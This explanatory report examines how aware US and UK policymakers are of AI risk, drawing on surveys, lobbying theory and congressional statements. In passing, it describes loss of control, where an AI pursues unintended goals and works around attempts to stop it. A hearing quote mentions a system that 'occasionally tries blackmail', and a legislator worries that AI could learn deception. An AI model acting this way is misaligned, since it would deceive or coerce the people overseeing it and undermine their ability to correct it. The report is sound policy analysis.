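# How much policymakers know about AI risk, and what outside advocates can add

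## What counts as awareness, and what counts as influence

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. The harm may come from misuse, such as using a capable model to help make a biological weapon; from malfunction; or from loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. Some researchers think misuse or loss of control could end in human extinction. Most of the concern is about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the stronger systems companies hope to build next.

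Prominent people have voiced this concern for years. In 2023, leading AI scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes opening meetings with that statement on behalf of the British campaign group ControlAI. García Martínez also quotes a UK technology secretary who told a security conference in 2025 that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic.

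Legislators encounter other AI problems far more often, such as deepfakes (fabricated video or audio of real people), job losses, and biased decisions about hiring or credit. *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reports that legislators in 48 American states introduced 1,346 AI bills in 2026. It also mentions a federal draft of nearly 270 pages on frontier models and a bill that would make chatbots verify their users' ages. A legislator can spend months on age checks without thinking about loss of control, so a busy AI agenda is poor evidence of attention to AI safety. Public pressure also affects some AI topics more than others. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) reports a 2024 study by Schiff in which public attention to AI on social media shaped Congress's agenda when the discussion was about economics, but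 not when it was about ethics.

### Five levels of awareness

Ellen Marsh, an invented member of the US House of Representatives from a farming district, is at a hearing when a colleague mentions loss of control. She recognises the phrase from a headline but could not say what it means. At this point she *has heard of* the risk. A few weeks later an engineer from her district spends an hour explaining it to her, and now she *can explain* it too. She can say that developers train a modern AI system on data instead of writing its behaviour line by line, and that they cannot reliably predict from the trained system what it will do in a new situation. It might pursue a goal that nobody meant to give it and work around attempts to stop it.

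Marsh can repeat all this and still not believe it. She may assume that a company's board would step in, as one British parliamentarian told ControlAI. She *takes it seriously* if she thinks the danger is likely enough and bad enough to need a government response. She *ranks it high* if it sits near the top of her list of priorities, alongside crop insurance and the rural hospital that is about to close. She *acts on it* when she spends time or political capital on it, by drafting a bill, pressing a witness at a hearing or casting a vote that annoys her party.

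People stop at each of these levels. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, an account by the pseudonymous advocate Orpheus of some 50 to 70 meetings in 2023, describes staff who seemed sincerely worried about extinction but had no plans to work on it. People also skip levels. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Transformer that congressional aides come to him because their boss "wants to do something on AI" and has given no other direction. That is a wish to act with very little explanation behind it. Marsh, too, might co-sponsor a bill on frontier models because a committee chair asked her to.

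For this reason, evidence about one level is weak evidence about the others. A survey can record that a legislator calls a risk serious, but not whether the legislator will still work on it when the farm bill comes up in the same week. Signing a public statement is an act, but it takes little effort, and the signatory may never return to the subject. The levels also apply to each risk separately, so Marsh could be an active legislator on deepfakes and have barely heard of loss of control.

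### How a legislative office takes in information

Legislators learn most of what they know about technical subjects through their staff, and they have few staff. A House member may employ up to 18 permanent staff, the same limit as in 1975, plus up to four others such as interns and part-timers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Salaries and Allowances* (2025). The average district has gained more than 240,000 people since 1975, according to the House Office of Inspector General's *Feasibility of Adjusting the Statutory Limitation on Number of Employees* (2021). The same report estimates that about seven of a member's staff work in the district, which leaves roughly eleven in Washington if every permanent post is full. Those eleven include the people who manage the member's schedule and talk to the press. In 2020, one service delivered 24.5 million mass messages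 from advocacy campaigns to House offices, or about 55,000 per office.

The chief of staff runs a typical office and advises the member on strategy. The legislative director is next in rank and leads the policy team. Legislative assistants come next; they each follow a set of subjects, write memos and draft bills. Legislative correspondents, who mostly answer mail, rank below them, followed by interns and fellows. Practice varies, and Orpheus notes that a trusted intern can be the office's authority on a subject. Rank matters to advocates because the member may never hear about a good conversation with a legislative correspondent.

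Each of these people handles many issues. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Staff* (2025) draws on job advertisements in which legislative assistants handle between one and nine issues, and House legislative directors handle up to seven while supervising everyone else. Advertisements show only what offices ask for, and the agency could not tell whether its sample was typical, but staff describe a similar load. In a survey summarised by LegBranch, a website about Congress, the average legislative staffer worked on two to six issue areas every day, and 43 percent planned to leave by the end of that Congress. An advocate who has taught one aide what loss of control means may have to start again with a successor two years later.

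British MPs have less help still. García Martínez puts the usual number of staff at three to five, which may be a little low. According to a written answer from March 2026, in Parallel Parliament's *Independent Parliamentary Standards Authority*, the authority (IPSA) budgets for a notional office of five full-time staff, and many MPs employ more. Much of the work is casework, or helping individual constituents with benefits, housing or visas. One person interviewed by PoliticsHome said casework has "taken over MPs' offices". In IPSA's *A brief history of taking the constituent seriously*, 34 percent of MPs' staff work on research and policy, 39 percent on casework and the rest on administration. At that rate, an office of five would have fewer than two people to cover all the policy questions before Parliament, though MPs can also turn to the House of Commons Library for research.

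An office in this position depends on whoever brings it information in a usable form, and its staff may not notice if that information is slanted. Hertel-Fernandez (2022) surveyed senior congressional staff and compared their guesses about constituents' opinions with the actual opinions. Staff who had more contact with corporate and conservative groups than with liberal and mass-membership groups were less likely to guess correctly.

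### Who influences policy, and what they add

A policymaker is a legislator, an official, or a staff member or adviser who works for one. An insider shapes policy from a post within government or a legislature, including fellows and experts on loan whose salary is paid by an outside foundation. An outside advocate is a person or group that tries to change policy without holding such a post. Companies also lobby from outside, but they have a commercial stake in the result and far more money, so it makes sense to count them separately. According to Transformer, Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025 and Google spent $16.5 million, across all subjects, not only AI.

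Added influence is the difference advocacy made compared with what would have happened without it. Suppose a bill had a 30 percent chance of passing on its own and a campaign raised that to 40 percent. If the bill passes, the campaigners can truthfully say they worked on it and it became law, but their added influence was ten percentage points. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the campaign.

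Advocates' own impressions are a weak guide to this difference. Courtesy is part of a staffer's job, and Orpheus and García Martínez both warn that nobody will tell a visitor that the meeting was a waste of time. They look instead for actions that require more of the host than politeness, such as introducing them to a colleague, sending a draft for comment or publicly supporting a campaign. Even so, the hosts are a partly self-selected group. García Martínez began with parliamentarians who were already interested in AI, and people who answer an email about AI risk probably differ from people who ignore it, so a high rate of support among those who took a meeting can't be assumed to hold across Parliament.

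Policymakers' public statements can understate or overstate their concern about AI risk. A legislator who fears loss of control may talk only about deepfakes because voters understand them, and one who doubts that risk may sign a letter about it to please a friend. Political scientists have ways to get more candid answers, such as the list experiment, in which respondents report how many statements on a list are true of them but not which ones. Half of them, chosen at random, get a list with one extra, embarrassing statement, and the difference between the two groups' average counts gives the share to whom it applies. Hertel-Fernandez used this method and found that about 45 percent of senior staff had changed their opinion of legislation after a group gave a campaign contribution to the legislator they worked for, which few would admit to an interviewer.

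Other events can also explain why a legislator acts. Marsh might introduce a bill a month after a briefing, but if in that month an AI system caused a scandal, the party leadership asked for ideas and a neighbouring state passed a law, the briefing is one of four possible causes. Comparing her with a similar legislator who had no briefing would help, unless the advocates chose her because she was already likely to act.

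### Lobbying as free labour

Lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which does not fit well with most people's picture of lobbying as an attempt to change a legislator's mind with arguments or money. Donations also look too small to buy much. One study of farm groups found that they paid only about $180 extra for a vote during the debate on the 1985 farm bill. And legislators regularly meet with research institutes and public interest groups that have neither donations nor voters to offer.

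Hall and Deardorff's *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006) explains all three facts with one idea. Legislators want progress on several issues, but their offices can't do all the work this takes. A lobbyist is a specialist who does some of that work for free, such as analyzing policy, drafting, writing speeches, and counting who will vote which way. This help doesn't change a legislator's preferences, but it lets her do more to act on them.

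Suppose Marsh's office has 100 hours a week for legislation and spends 20 of them on AI. An advocate gives her a finished speech that saves ten hours. She now has the equivalent of 110 hours, and if she divides them in the same proportions as before, AI gets 22. AI has gained two hours, and the other eight go to crop insurance and her other issues. With a colleague who already spends 60 of 100 hours on AI, the same help would have added six. Help therefore adds the most work on AI when it goes to the strongest allies, especially those who get a lot done, such as committee chairs.

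In practice, an office usually has to do some work of its own before it can use an advocate's help, so Hall and Deardorff prefer to compare the help to a matching grant. If the advocate offers an hour of drafting for each hour that Marsh's aide spends on an AI bill, every hour the aide moves from another subject produces two hours of progress on AI, which gives Marsh a reason to shift some of the aide's time.

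On this account, lobbying helps legislators who already take a risk seriously to act on it, and has much less to do with the earlier levels. Hall and Deardorff expect lobbyists to try direct persuasion only when a legislator's own preference is weak, a public vote is likely and the result is in doubt, and they think these three conditions seldom occur together. Their theory assumes that allies exist and that lobbyists can recognise them. AI risk is a new subject, and Orpheus found that most staff had no firm view on it in 2023, so a round of introductory meetings may be worth holding mainly to find allies.

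Under this theory, researchers should also count legislators' effort, because studies that compare lobbying contacts with votes will miss extra work by legislators who would have voted the same way anyway. But free labour can also replace work that the office would have done itself, as eight of the ten hours did in Marsh's case, so counting an advocate's drafts can overstate the influence they added. Public interest groups can gain influence by giving this kind of help, but they are not on equal terms with business, because organisations that can afford more analysts can give away more help.

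### Windows for new policy

The American political scientist John Kingdon published a theory in 1984 that addresses timing, which Hall and Deardorff say little about. He separated three streams of activity that run largely independently. In the first, people come to see some condition as a problem that government should solve. In the second, specialists work out proposals, often years before anyone asks for them. The third is politics, which includes elections, the public mood and pressure from organised groups. A policy window opens when a recognised problem, a workable proposal and the political will to adopt it come together. Kingdon used the term "policy entrepreneurs" for people inside or outside government who try to join the streams.

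Policy windows close quickly, and most close unused. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that attention often shifts to another problem before anyone can design a solution from scratch, so the solution may have to exist beforehand. This helps to explain why so many congressional staff asked Orpheus for draft legislation, which Orpheus had not brought.

A disaster or scandal does not open a policy window by itself. Signé cites Birkland's finding that the effect of such an event depends on the setting, including how clear its causes are and whether organised groups are ready to use it. Reaching the agenda is also far from passing a law. Later scholars split Kingdon's window into two, one in which a problem and a proposal win attention and another in which supporters have to bargain to get the proposal past vetoes and party divisions. Outside advocates might or might not matter in either window.

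The theory suggests judging advocates' added influence by exactly what they changed. After a serious AI incident, a legislature might pass some law whatever advocates do, and they might affect only its contents, because their draft was the one available. In another case, they might only get a law passed a year earlier than it would have been anyway. The theory's weakness is that windows are easy to find after a law has passed but hard to spot beforehand. As Signé recounts, Cairney and Zahariadis tried to make the theory testable by listing signs that can be checked in advance, including a sudden change in the statistics on a problem, a proposal that is technically feasible at an acceptable cost, and little organised opposition.

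## Surveys of elected officials and their staff

Legislators seldom answer surveys, so much of the evidence on what policymakers think about AI comes from people who are easier to reach. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), one of the few academic studies, reports answers from 524 county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and another 504 in spring 2023. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys. CivicPulse, a nonprofit that surveys officials for researchers, drew random samples from places with more than 1,000 residents. Other surveys cover people closer to national lawmaking, but most come from consultancies, news outlets and an advocacy network, and their samples are weaker.

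### How well informed officials feel

Hatz and colleagues asked local officials whether they would feel "adequately informed" if they had to make decisions about AI in their current position. Across the two waves, 52 percent said no, though the paper gives this figure as 54 percent in another passage, and 30 percent said yes. Many officials may have seen little need to learn more, because 57 percent thought their local government was unlikely to have to make decisions about AI in the next few years. A township official who imagined such a decision was probably thinking of police cameras or office software, since towns don't regulate frontier models.

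*MP survey 2023* (2023) reports a YouGov poll of 108 British MPs, run online from 3 to 31 May 2023 for Appraise, a network of people who work in AI policy and advocacy. Only 23 percent of the MPs felt they understood what AI meant for citizens and society. Carter adds in *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do — And Not Do?* that just 6 percent thought existing regulators had the skills to regulate AI, a job the government was planning to give them.

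YouGov matched its sample to the make-up of the House of Commons, but 108 MPs is only a sixth of the House. Even if the sample were random, the true figure could easily be seven or eight points above or below 23 percent. Appraise does not seem to have published a later wave, and the July 2024 general election replaced about half of all MPs.

Both surveys asked people to rate their own knowledge rather than testing it. A legislator who has learned how much experts disagree about AI may feel less informed than a colleague who has read one article. The answers show that many officials will admit to gaps in their knowledge, which is useful to advocates offering briefings, but they don't measure how many officials could explain loss of control.

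Some people judge legislators' understanding of AI by whether they use it themselves. Penta Group, a consultancy that helps companies follow policy, surveyed 2,060 people in and around the US federal government in early 2026. According to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026), six in ten said they used AI at least once a day. The share who said it informed their view of a topic rose from 17 percent in 2025 to 27 percent, level with experts and web searches. Sixty-nine percent of Republicans used AI daily, compared with 57 percent of Democrats, and 13 percent of Democrats did not use it in their daily work at all.

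Members of Congress may use AI much less than the people around them. For *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it*, Otterbein, Solender and Kight (2026) interviewed more than two dozen members and governors who had rarely or never tried it. "Heavens no," said Senator Roger Wicker, who chairs the Armed Services Committee. The reporters were looking for a story, so their interviews don't show what share of Congress avoids AI. The article also names some enthusiasts, including Representative Don Beyer, who took a master's degree in machine learning in his seventies. The interviews are still compatible with Penta's figures, because Congress has only 535 voting members, and more than 1,500 of Penta's 2,060 respondents must therefore have been staff, officials or others.

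Using AI may not help much with understanding its risks. Senator Jim Banks told Axios that experience helps when writing laws about AI, while Senator Tim Kaine said he had read a lot about it and didn't need to use it. Kaine has a point when the risk is loss of control, because someone who uses a chatbot to summarise email learns little about whether its developer could stop a more capable system that was working around its instructions. But someone who has never tried a current model may badly underestimate what it can do, and then loss of control sounds like science fiction. Representative Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, said in the same article that she needed a "primer on AI".

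### Support for regulating AI

Officials who felt uninformed still wanted AI regulated. The share of the local officials who agreed that government should regulate AI rose from 56 percent in 2022 to 74 percent in 2023. Support rose more among Republicans, from 43 to 68 percent, than among Democrats, from 75 to 84 percent. Over the same period, the share of all the local officials who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35 to 55 percent, while the share who expected it to be positive fell from 37 to 22 percent.

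Oddly, Hatz and colleagues found no statistically significant change between the two waves in officials' expectations about any particular effect of AI. The survey listed 17 things that AI might affect between 2025 and 2050, such as jobs, mental health and the chance of a war between great powers. Combining the two years, 83 percent of officials expected more surveillance, 69 percent expected more misinformation and 56 percent thought a great-power war would become more likely. The officials seem to have become more worried about AI in general but not about any specific effect, as one might expect if they had seen many more headlines about AI but had not studied it.

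That reading is tentative. CivicPulse surveyed different people each year, so the results can't show whether any individual official changed their mind. The question about 2100 also measured the result of an experiment within the survey, so what respondents read beforehand may have affected their answers. Other things also happened between the two waves besides the release of ChatGPT.

Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers about most of AI's likely effects, but Democrats were more supportive of nearly all fifteen policies in the survey. Overall, 72 percent favoured regulation to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair. Each official saw only five of the policies, so about 340 people answered the question about regulation. Fifty-eight percent rejected a universal basic income, so officials were not simply agreeing with every policy they saw.

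These officials said they took AI's harms seriously, but to find out whether policymakers rank AI high, a survey has to make them choose between AI and other subjects. The Penta survey did this in a limited way. Penta Group's *What June 2 Tells Us About AI in the Next Congress* (2026) reports that respondents picked the three areas "in the greatest need of additional federal regulation" from a list of 18. AI came first with 51 percent, ahead of cryptocurrencies (34 percent), healthcare costs (27 percent), data privacy (21 percent) and firearms (19 percent).

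This is the best evidence that federal policymakers gave AI priority before the autumn of 2026, but it has several weaknesses:

- The list consisted mostly of industries and products. It left out taxes, immigration and defence, so a respondent could put AI first here and still spend the week on the budget.
- The question did not say what the regulation would be for. Someone who wanted a ban on deepfakes and someone who feared extinction would both have ticked AI.
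- Penta's sample included "key opinion formers" from outside government as well as policymakers and their staff. Penta's article does not say how many of each took part, how it recruited them or how many people declined.
- Penta sells its research to companies that want to know where regulation is heading. That gives it a reason to get the answer right, but also a reason to publicise results that make the subject look urgent.

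The article also shows how far apart the parties are in public. Penta scored 161 candidates in the June 2 primaries on a scale from -100 ("shut it down") to +100 ("unleash the AI"), using their websites, press coverage and social media. It then simulated the elections 10,000 times. Democrats averaged -31 and Republicans +34. The scale has no obvious place for a candidate who likes AI but worries about losing control of it.

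Senior congressional staff have also answered for their bosses. Punchbowl News, which covers Congress, works with the public affairs firm LSG on a regular anonymous survey of these staff called the Canvass. An early edition, *The Canvass Capitol Hill*, seems to date from 2023 or early 2024, judging by the bills it lists. In it, 63 percent said their member thought it important for Congress to prioritise legislation on the potential risks of AI, and only 14 percent said their member thought it unimportant. The share answering "important" was 71 percent in Democratic offices and 55 percent in Republican ones.

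A chief of staff should know the member's views fairly well, but the question was easy to say yes to. Staff could call any number of subjects important, whereas Penta's respondents could choose at most three. The two results suggest that most federal policymakers thought AI needed some new law and that about half would rank it among their top priorities for regulation, but they don't show that anyone was working on it.

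### What congressional staff expect to pass

The same early edition of the Canvass asked which bills Congress was likely to pass that year. Only 13 percent of the staff chose AI regulation, even though most said their boss wanted Congress to make AI risk a priority. By comparison, 82 percent chose a bill to renew the Federal Aviation Administration's authority, and 61 percent chose the farm bill.

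Expectations were no higher in April 2026, when Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* found that 11 percent of senior staff expected a federal AI framework to pass before the end of that Congress. For the farm bill the figure was 48 percent, and for protections for children online it was 43 percent. The same staff were not pessimistic about legislation in general, since 60 percent expected a housing bill to pass and 94 percent expected Congress to renew the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act.

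The similar figures of 13 and 11 percent are not good evidence that expectations stayed the same for two years or more, because the questions were too different. The earlier question was about AI regulation of any kind within a calendar year, while the 2026 question was about a "framework" within the life of a Congress. Democrats were slightly more hopeful than Republicans in the earlier edition, by 16 percent to 11, but in 2026 just 5 percent of Democratic staff expected a framework to pass, against 18 percent of Republicans. Republicans controlled both chambers by then, and staff in both parties probably assumed that any framework would be a Republican one.

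The samples are also small. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill November 2025 Edition* (2025), the only edition with full results on AI, surveyed 85 staff (41 Democrats and 44 Republicans). They had volunteered for the Canvass, and more were communications directors (23 percent) than legislative directors (11 percent). If the April 2026 edition had about as many respondents, the 11 percent it reported would be about nine people.

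The November edition asked about pre-emption, a federal law or order that overrides state laws on the same subject. A quarter of the staff thought Congress was likely to override state AI rules in 2026, but only 4 percent thought it very likely. In a small sign of what staff did and did not know, 19 percent said they didn't know whether Congress would pass limits on semiconductor exports, which cover the chips used to train frontier models. No more than 8 percent said this about any of the other nine bills on the list.

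Because these are forecasts about Congress, they don't belong on any level of awareness, but they help explain why offices stop before the last one. An aide with a few spare hours can spend them on a farm bill that has an even chance of passing or an AI bill that almost everyone expects to fail. Choosing the farm bill is sensible even for an aide who thinks AI is the greater danger, and explaining the danger better wouldn't change that. An advocate would help such an office more by showing that the AI bill had a sponsor in the other party or a committee chair willing to schedule a vote.

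All of these answers predate September 2026, when alarm about AI spread through Congress. No survey of policymakers seems to have appeared since, and the new polling is of the public. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll, published on October 7, in which most voters thought Congress and the administration were not taking AI's risks seriously enough. The poll is evidence about the pressure on legislators but not about their knowledge, because voters have little means of knowing what their representative understands.

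### Federal or state rules

In early 2026, the Capitol Pulse survey asked congressional aides which level of government should regulate AI. HillFaith's *Most Congressional Aides Want Fed/State Mix of AI Regs* reports that 57 percent wanted a "reasonable combination" of federal and state rules, 37 percent wanted federal rules only, 3 percent wanted state rules only, and 3 percent preferred presidential orders. Republican and Democratic aides chose the combination at almost exactly the same rate.

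Ohio state legislators split by party over which level of government should regulate AI. The Gongwer-Werth poll, a recurring anonymous survey of the state's General Assembly, included six questions about AI on 2 March 2026. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* reports that 73 percent of Democrats wanted federal regulation and 7 percent wanted state regulation. Among Republicans, 28 percent wanted federal regulation, 40 percent wanted state regulation and 8 percent wanted none.

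The difference may come mostly from the answer choices. Axios mentions no option for a mixture in the Ohio poll, so people who wanted both had to pick one or call themselves undecided. The aides could choose a mixture, and the word "reasonable" made that option attractive. The percentages for their four answers add up to 100, so either no aides were undecided or the results leave out any who were.

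Neither poll is strong evidence. Only 40 of Ohio's 132 legislators replied. The percentages are consistent with 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, which would mean that only one Democrat favoured state regulation. HillFaith gives no sample size for the aides. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) describes the result as the view of a strong majority of "those who draft America's laws". It puts the number of aides on Capitol Hill at 12,000 and their average age at 27, so a typical aide is much more junior than the people surveyed in the Canvass, half of whom had worked in Congress for ten years or more.

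Punchbowl News' *Lawmakers want Congress to lead on AI regulation* reports that the Canvass found most lawmakers wanted Congress to take the lead. The respondents were again senior staff, not lawmakers, and their seniority could have affected the answers. Wanting Congress to lead is also compatible with leaving some of the work to the states, so the two surveys may not disagree.

A preference for federal or state rules is also very weak evidence of awareness of AI risk. A Republican may favour state regulation of AI for the same reasons he favours state regulation of insurance. The Ohio legislators were much less sure about AI itself. Thirty-eight percent were undecided about whether state government should use it more, and 39 percent about whether students should use it for schoolwork. Their general view was favourable. Only 10 percent saw AI primarily as a threat to jobs, and 3 percent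 thought people should avoid it.

### Which risks officials have in mind

None of the published questions from these surveys mentions loss of control or human extinction. In the survey of local officials, the closest items were great-power war and the overall effect of AI by 2100. The British poll covered MPs' comfort with particular uses of AI. Two-thirds were uncomfortable with the spread of AI-generated content and 46 percent with AI making decisions about credit scores and insurance premiums, while 57 percent were comfortable with AI filtering their email for spam. The Canvass referred to "potential risks" without naming any, and the entry on Penta's list was simply "artificial intelligence."

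The surveys therefore can't place anyone at any level of knowledge about loss of control, including the lowest. An official who wants AI regulated may never have heard of loss of control. Adding a question on extinction would help only a little, because respondents would learn of the risk from the question and many would politely agree that it was serious. A better survey would first ask officials to name, in their own words, the AI risks that worry them most.

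Official reports come close to answering that question. When the analysis for *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) was done, 31 American states had set up committees to study AI, and 18 had published a report. The paper, by researchers from the University of Washington and the Center for Democracy & Technology, lists every risk the reports mentioned, however briefly, and compares the results with the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 700 risks from 65 research documents.

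None of the 18 reports mentioned the risk of an AI system pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones, a risk that appeared in 48 percent of the research documents. Two or three reports mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm (the paper gives both 16 and 13 percent), compared with 57 percent of the documents. Two mentioned AI with dangerous capabilities. Other harms came up more often. Eleven reports discussed unfair discrimination, and nine raised the difficulty of understanding how AI systems reach their results, a larger share than in the research. The committees gave more space to benefits than to risks in every sector the researchers examined, and listed no risks for agriculture.

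The comparison is a little unfair to the committees because the repository draws on documents written to classify AI risks, which naturally cover more of them. Many committees had a narrower job. Ten of the 18 reports gave better government operations as a motive, and Indiana's task force looked at how state agencies used AI. The Vermont report dates from 2020, well before ChatGPT, and none is later than 2025.

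The committees' sources may also be part of the explanation. New Jersey's report drew on 35 outside contributors, including 19 from industry, 11 from universities and three from civic groups. Kentucky's committee heard from Microsoft and Google. But industry witnesses can't be the whole explanation, since the heads of several AI companies had publicly warned that AI could cause human extinction by the time most of the reports came out.

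It is still striking that no report mentions loss of control, since a single passing sentence would have counted. This fits a pattern in which policymakers worry about AI and want rules for it, but have in mind the harms that already affect their constituents. The reports show that no committee thought the risk important enough to put in writing, but they don't prove that members had never heard of it. A member could have read about loss of control and left it out because the governor had asked about chatbots in state offices.

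## What members of Congress have said in public

Unlike anonymous surveys, public statements can show what a particular legislator thinks, and members of Congress make many of them. In the first half of 2026, two people each set out to classify every member of Congress by what they had said about AI. One found Democrats and Republicans about equally likely to take very advanced AI seriously, while the other found a large gap between the parties. These results can both be true because the two projects measured different things.

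### A classification by language models

zroe1 (2026), in *What Washington Says About AGI*, described the first project in January. The name is a pseudonym on LessWrong, an online forum popular with people who work on AI risk, and the title refers to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI able to do most intellectual work about as well as people. Two language models did the reading. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from Anthropic, searched the web for every member's statements about AI. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, then scored each member on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about a risk to humanity as a whole, and how far rivalry with China explained their views. The whole exercise cost about $300.

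Claude found no substantial quotes from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. Some of them may never have said much about AI, and the search may have missed quotes from others. About 20 members took AGI seriously, and zroe1 saw no relation between members' scores on this question and their place on a left-right scale from GovTrack, a website that tracks Congress. The post names ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats.

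The Democrats and Republicans on the list tend to fear different things. *What Washington Says About AGI* describes nine of the ten Democrats, and Sanders, as at least somewhat concerned about safety, but only four of the ten Republicans, one of them with a "maybe". The other six Republicans and the remaining Democrat, Elissa Slotkin, were mainly concerned with beating China. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat and physicist on the list, said he had become much more worried about AI because many living things have evolved strategies of deception and AI algorithms might too. Representative Brett Guthrie, a Republican on the list, said that winning "the war for AI" was as important as keeping the dollar as the world's reserve currency.

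Guthrie's remark does not mention AGI, and some other entries are equally weak evidence. The evidence for Representative Dan Crenshaw is a podcast he recorded in 2023 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who argues that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. Representative Eric Burlison's entry quotes him predicting that AI would be among the century's "most consequential technology transformations", which someone with no views on AGI might also say.

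The scores are also noisy because language models tend to give unsteady answers when asked for a number on a scale. To reduce the noise, the program averaged GPT-4o's possible answers, weighted by their probability, as zroe1 explained in the comments on *What Washington Says About AGI*. If the model had a 60 percent chance of answering 90 and a 40 percent chance of answering 30, the member got 66. This is steadier than a single answer, but it can make a member whose statements support two opposite readings look like a moderate. zroe1 checked the quotes in the post and many others and found few errors, but only spot-checked the scores, so the quotes are better evidence than the scores.

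### A classification by a journalist

Anusha Mathur, an editor at the Washington news outlet NOTUS, published the second classification about five months later. She built a database of members' statements and bills, and found enough to classify 256 members as generally critical of AI, generally positive, or mixed. (Her party totals add up to 255.) She usually classified members who had sponsored a bill for more safeguards as critical, and those who wanted looser rules so that companies could build AI infrastructure faster as positive.

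Mathur labeled nearly 70 percent of the Republicans as positive and nearly 60 percent of the Democrats as critical. In each party, fewer than 15 percent got the opposite label. She called her method "inherently subjective" and tried to correct for this by emailing every member to ask whether they agreed with their label. Ten gave her interviews and 38 more sent statements.

The replies changed her results. Anxious press aides for Democrats called, texted and emailed to say that "critical" was an oversimplification and that their bosses had nuanced views. Her first version had put a dozen more Democrats in the critical group. Adding them back would raise the Democratic figure from just under 60 percent to about 68, almost the mirror image of the Republican one. Only one Republican office asked for a change, from mixed to positive.

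Representative Dave Min, a California Democrat, was one of the members Mathur reclassified. She had called him critical because he said at a House roundtable in April 2026 that unless Congress dealt with AI's challenges, "we're going to have a revolution on our hands". After her email, Min sent a statement that praised AI's "tremendous innovation" before mentioning safety and jobs, and she changed his classification to mixed. Yet Min was hardly hiding the earlier remark, since his office posted a copy of a news report containing it, *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), on his official website.

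Min may have been right that the label didn't fit, since someone can fear social upheaval from AI and still like the technology. But crude labels probably weren't the whole problem, because Republicans with mixed feelings didn't complain about "positive" as often. Many Democrats seem to have disliked being seen as opponents of AI, whatever they thought of its risks. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, suggested campaign money to Mathur as one reason. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) found that the two largest AI political action committees, which raise and spend money on elections, had spent at least $44 million on 40 congressional candidates by the end of June. Some Democrats also worry about falling behind China, and most of the Democrats Mathur interviewed said they wanted to protect consumers, not hold back technology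 companies.

Her final figures therefore combine what members had said with how some of them wanted to appear when a journalist asked. She adjusted labels only for members who answered, so two members who had said the same things could end up in different groups because only one office replied to the email.

Even a sincere statement may not lead to action. A reader of zroe1's post who had recently started working in policy warned that a politician can say "I am concerned by X" and then vote against every bill about X, because every bill has some flaw to object to. Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat with a computer science degree, has said that AI could "destroy the world, literally", and zroe1 lists him as worried about safety. In 2024, while co-chairing the House AI task force, Lieu told Politico that "maybe we should be scared" of frontier models, but that he would need to know the specific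 harm before he could legislate (*In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*).

### Why the two results differ on party

A Democrat who has campaigned for privacy rules and never thought about AGI would count as critical in Mathur's database and score low in zroe1's. A Republican who expects AGI within a few years and wants the United States to build it first would count as positive in Mathur's and score high in zroe1's. If similar shares of each party believe in AGI, attitudes to regulation could divide the parties even though belief in AGI does not.

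Penta Group's scores for candidates in the June primaries also measured support for regulation and, like Mathur's result, put the parties far apart. The party split in zroe1's score for worry about humanity as a whole falls between the splits on regulation and on expecting AGI. Most of the members with the highest scores were Democrats, though zroe1 thought the plot looked "mostly like noise". On this evidence, party was a good guide to whether a member wanted rules for AI but a poor guide to whether the member expected AGI.

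Neither project measured how well anyone understood loss of control. Hearings are better evidence of understanding, because members have to phrase questions and react to the answers.

### The House China committee, June 2025

On 25 June 2025, a House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on why American AI must lead. The witnesses were Thomas Mahnken, a defence strategist; Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; and Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who now works for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reported that members had shown a level of awareness that "would have been unthinkable just months ago". By contrast, at a Senate hearing the month before, the discussion had shifted from reining AI in to building it out, according to a commentator quoted in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*.

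*Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), the official transcript of a hearing of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, records questions from fourteen members. Four of them raised the possibility of an AI system acting against its makers' wishes. Most of the other questions were about smuggled chips, Chinese propaganda, electricity, jobs and state laws.

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, gave the best account of the technology. He said that programmers no longer write each rule a system follows, that AI would soon do its own research and development, and that it might solve problems "in ways sometimes that we can't control". But he then asked how the United States could make the most of automated AI research while keeping China from doing the same. Clark replied that nobody would want a system to design its own successor if it occasionally tries blackmail.

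Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, put the question most directly, asking whether a loss of control "by any nation-state, including our own" could create an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. She had spent most of her five minutes on agency budgets and infrastructure, so nobody answered aloud and she had to ask for replies in writing.

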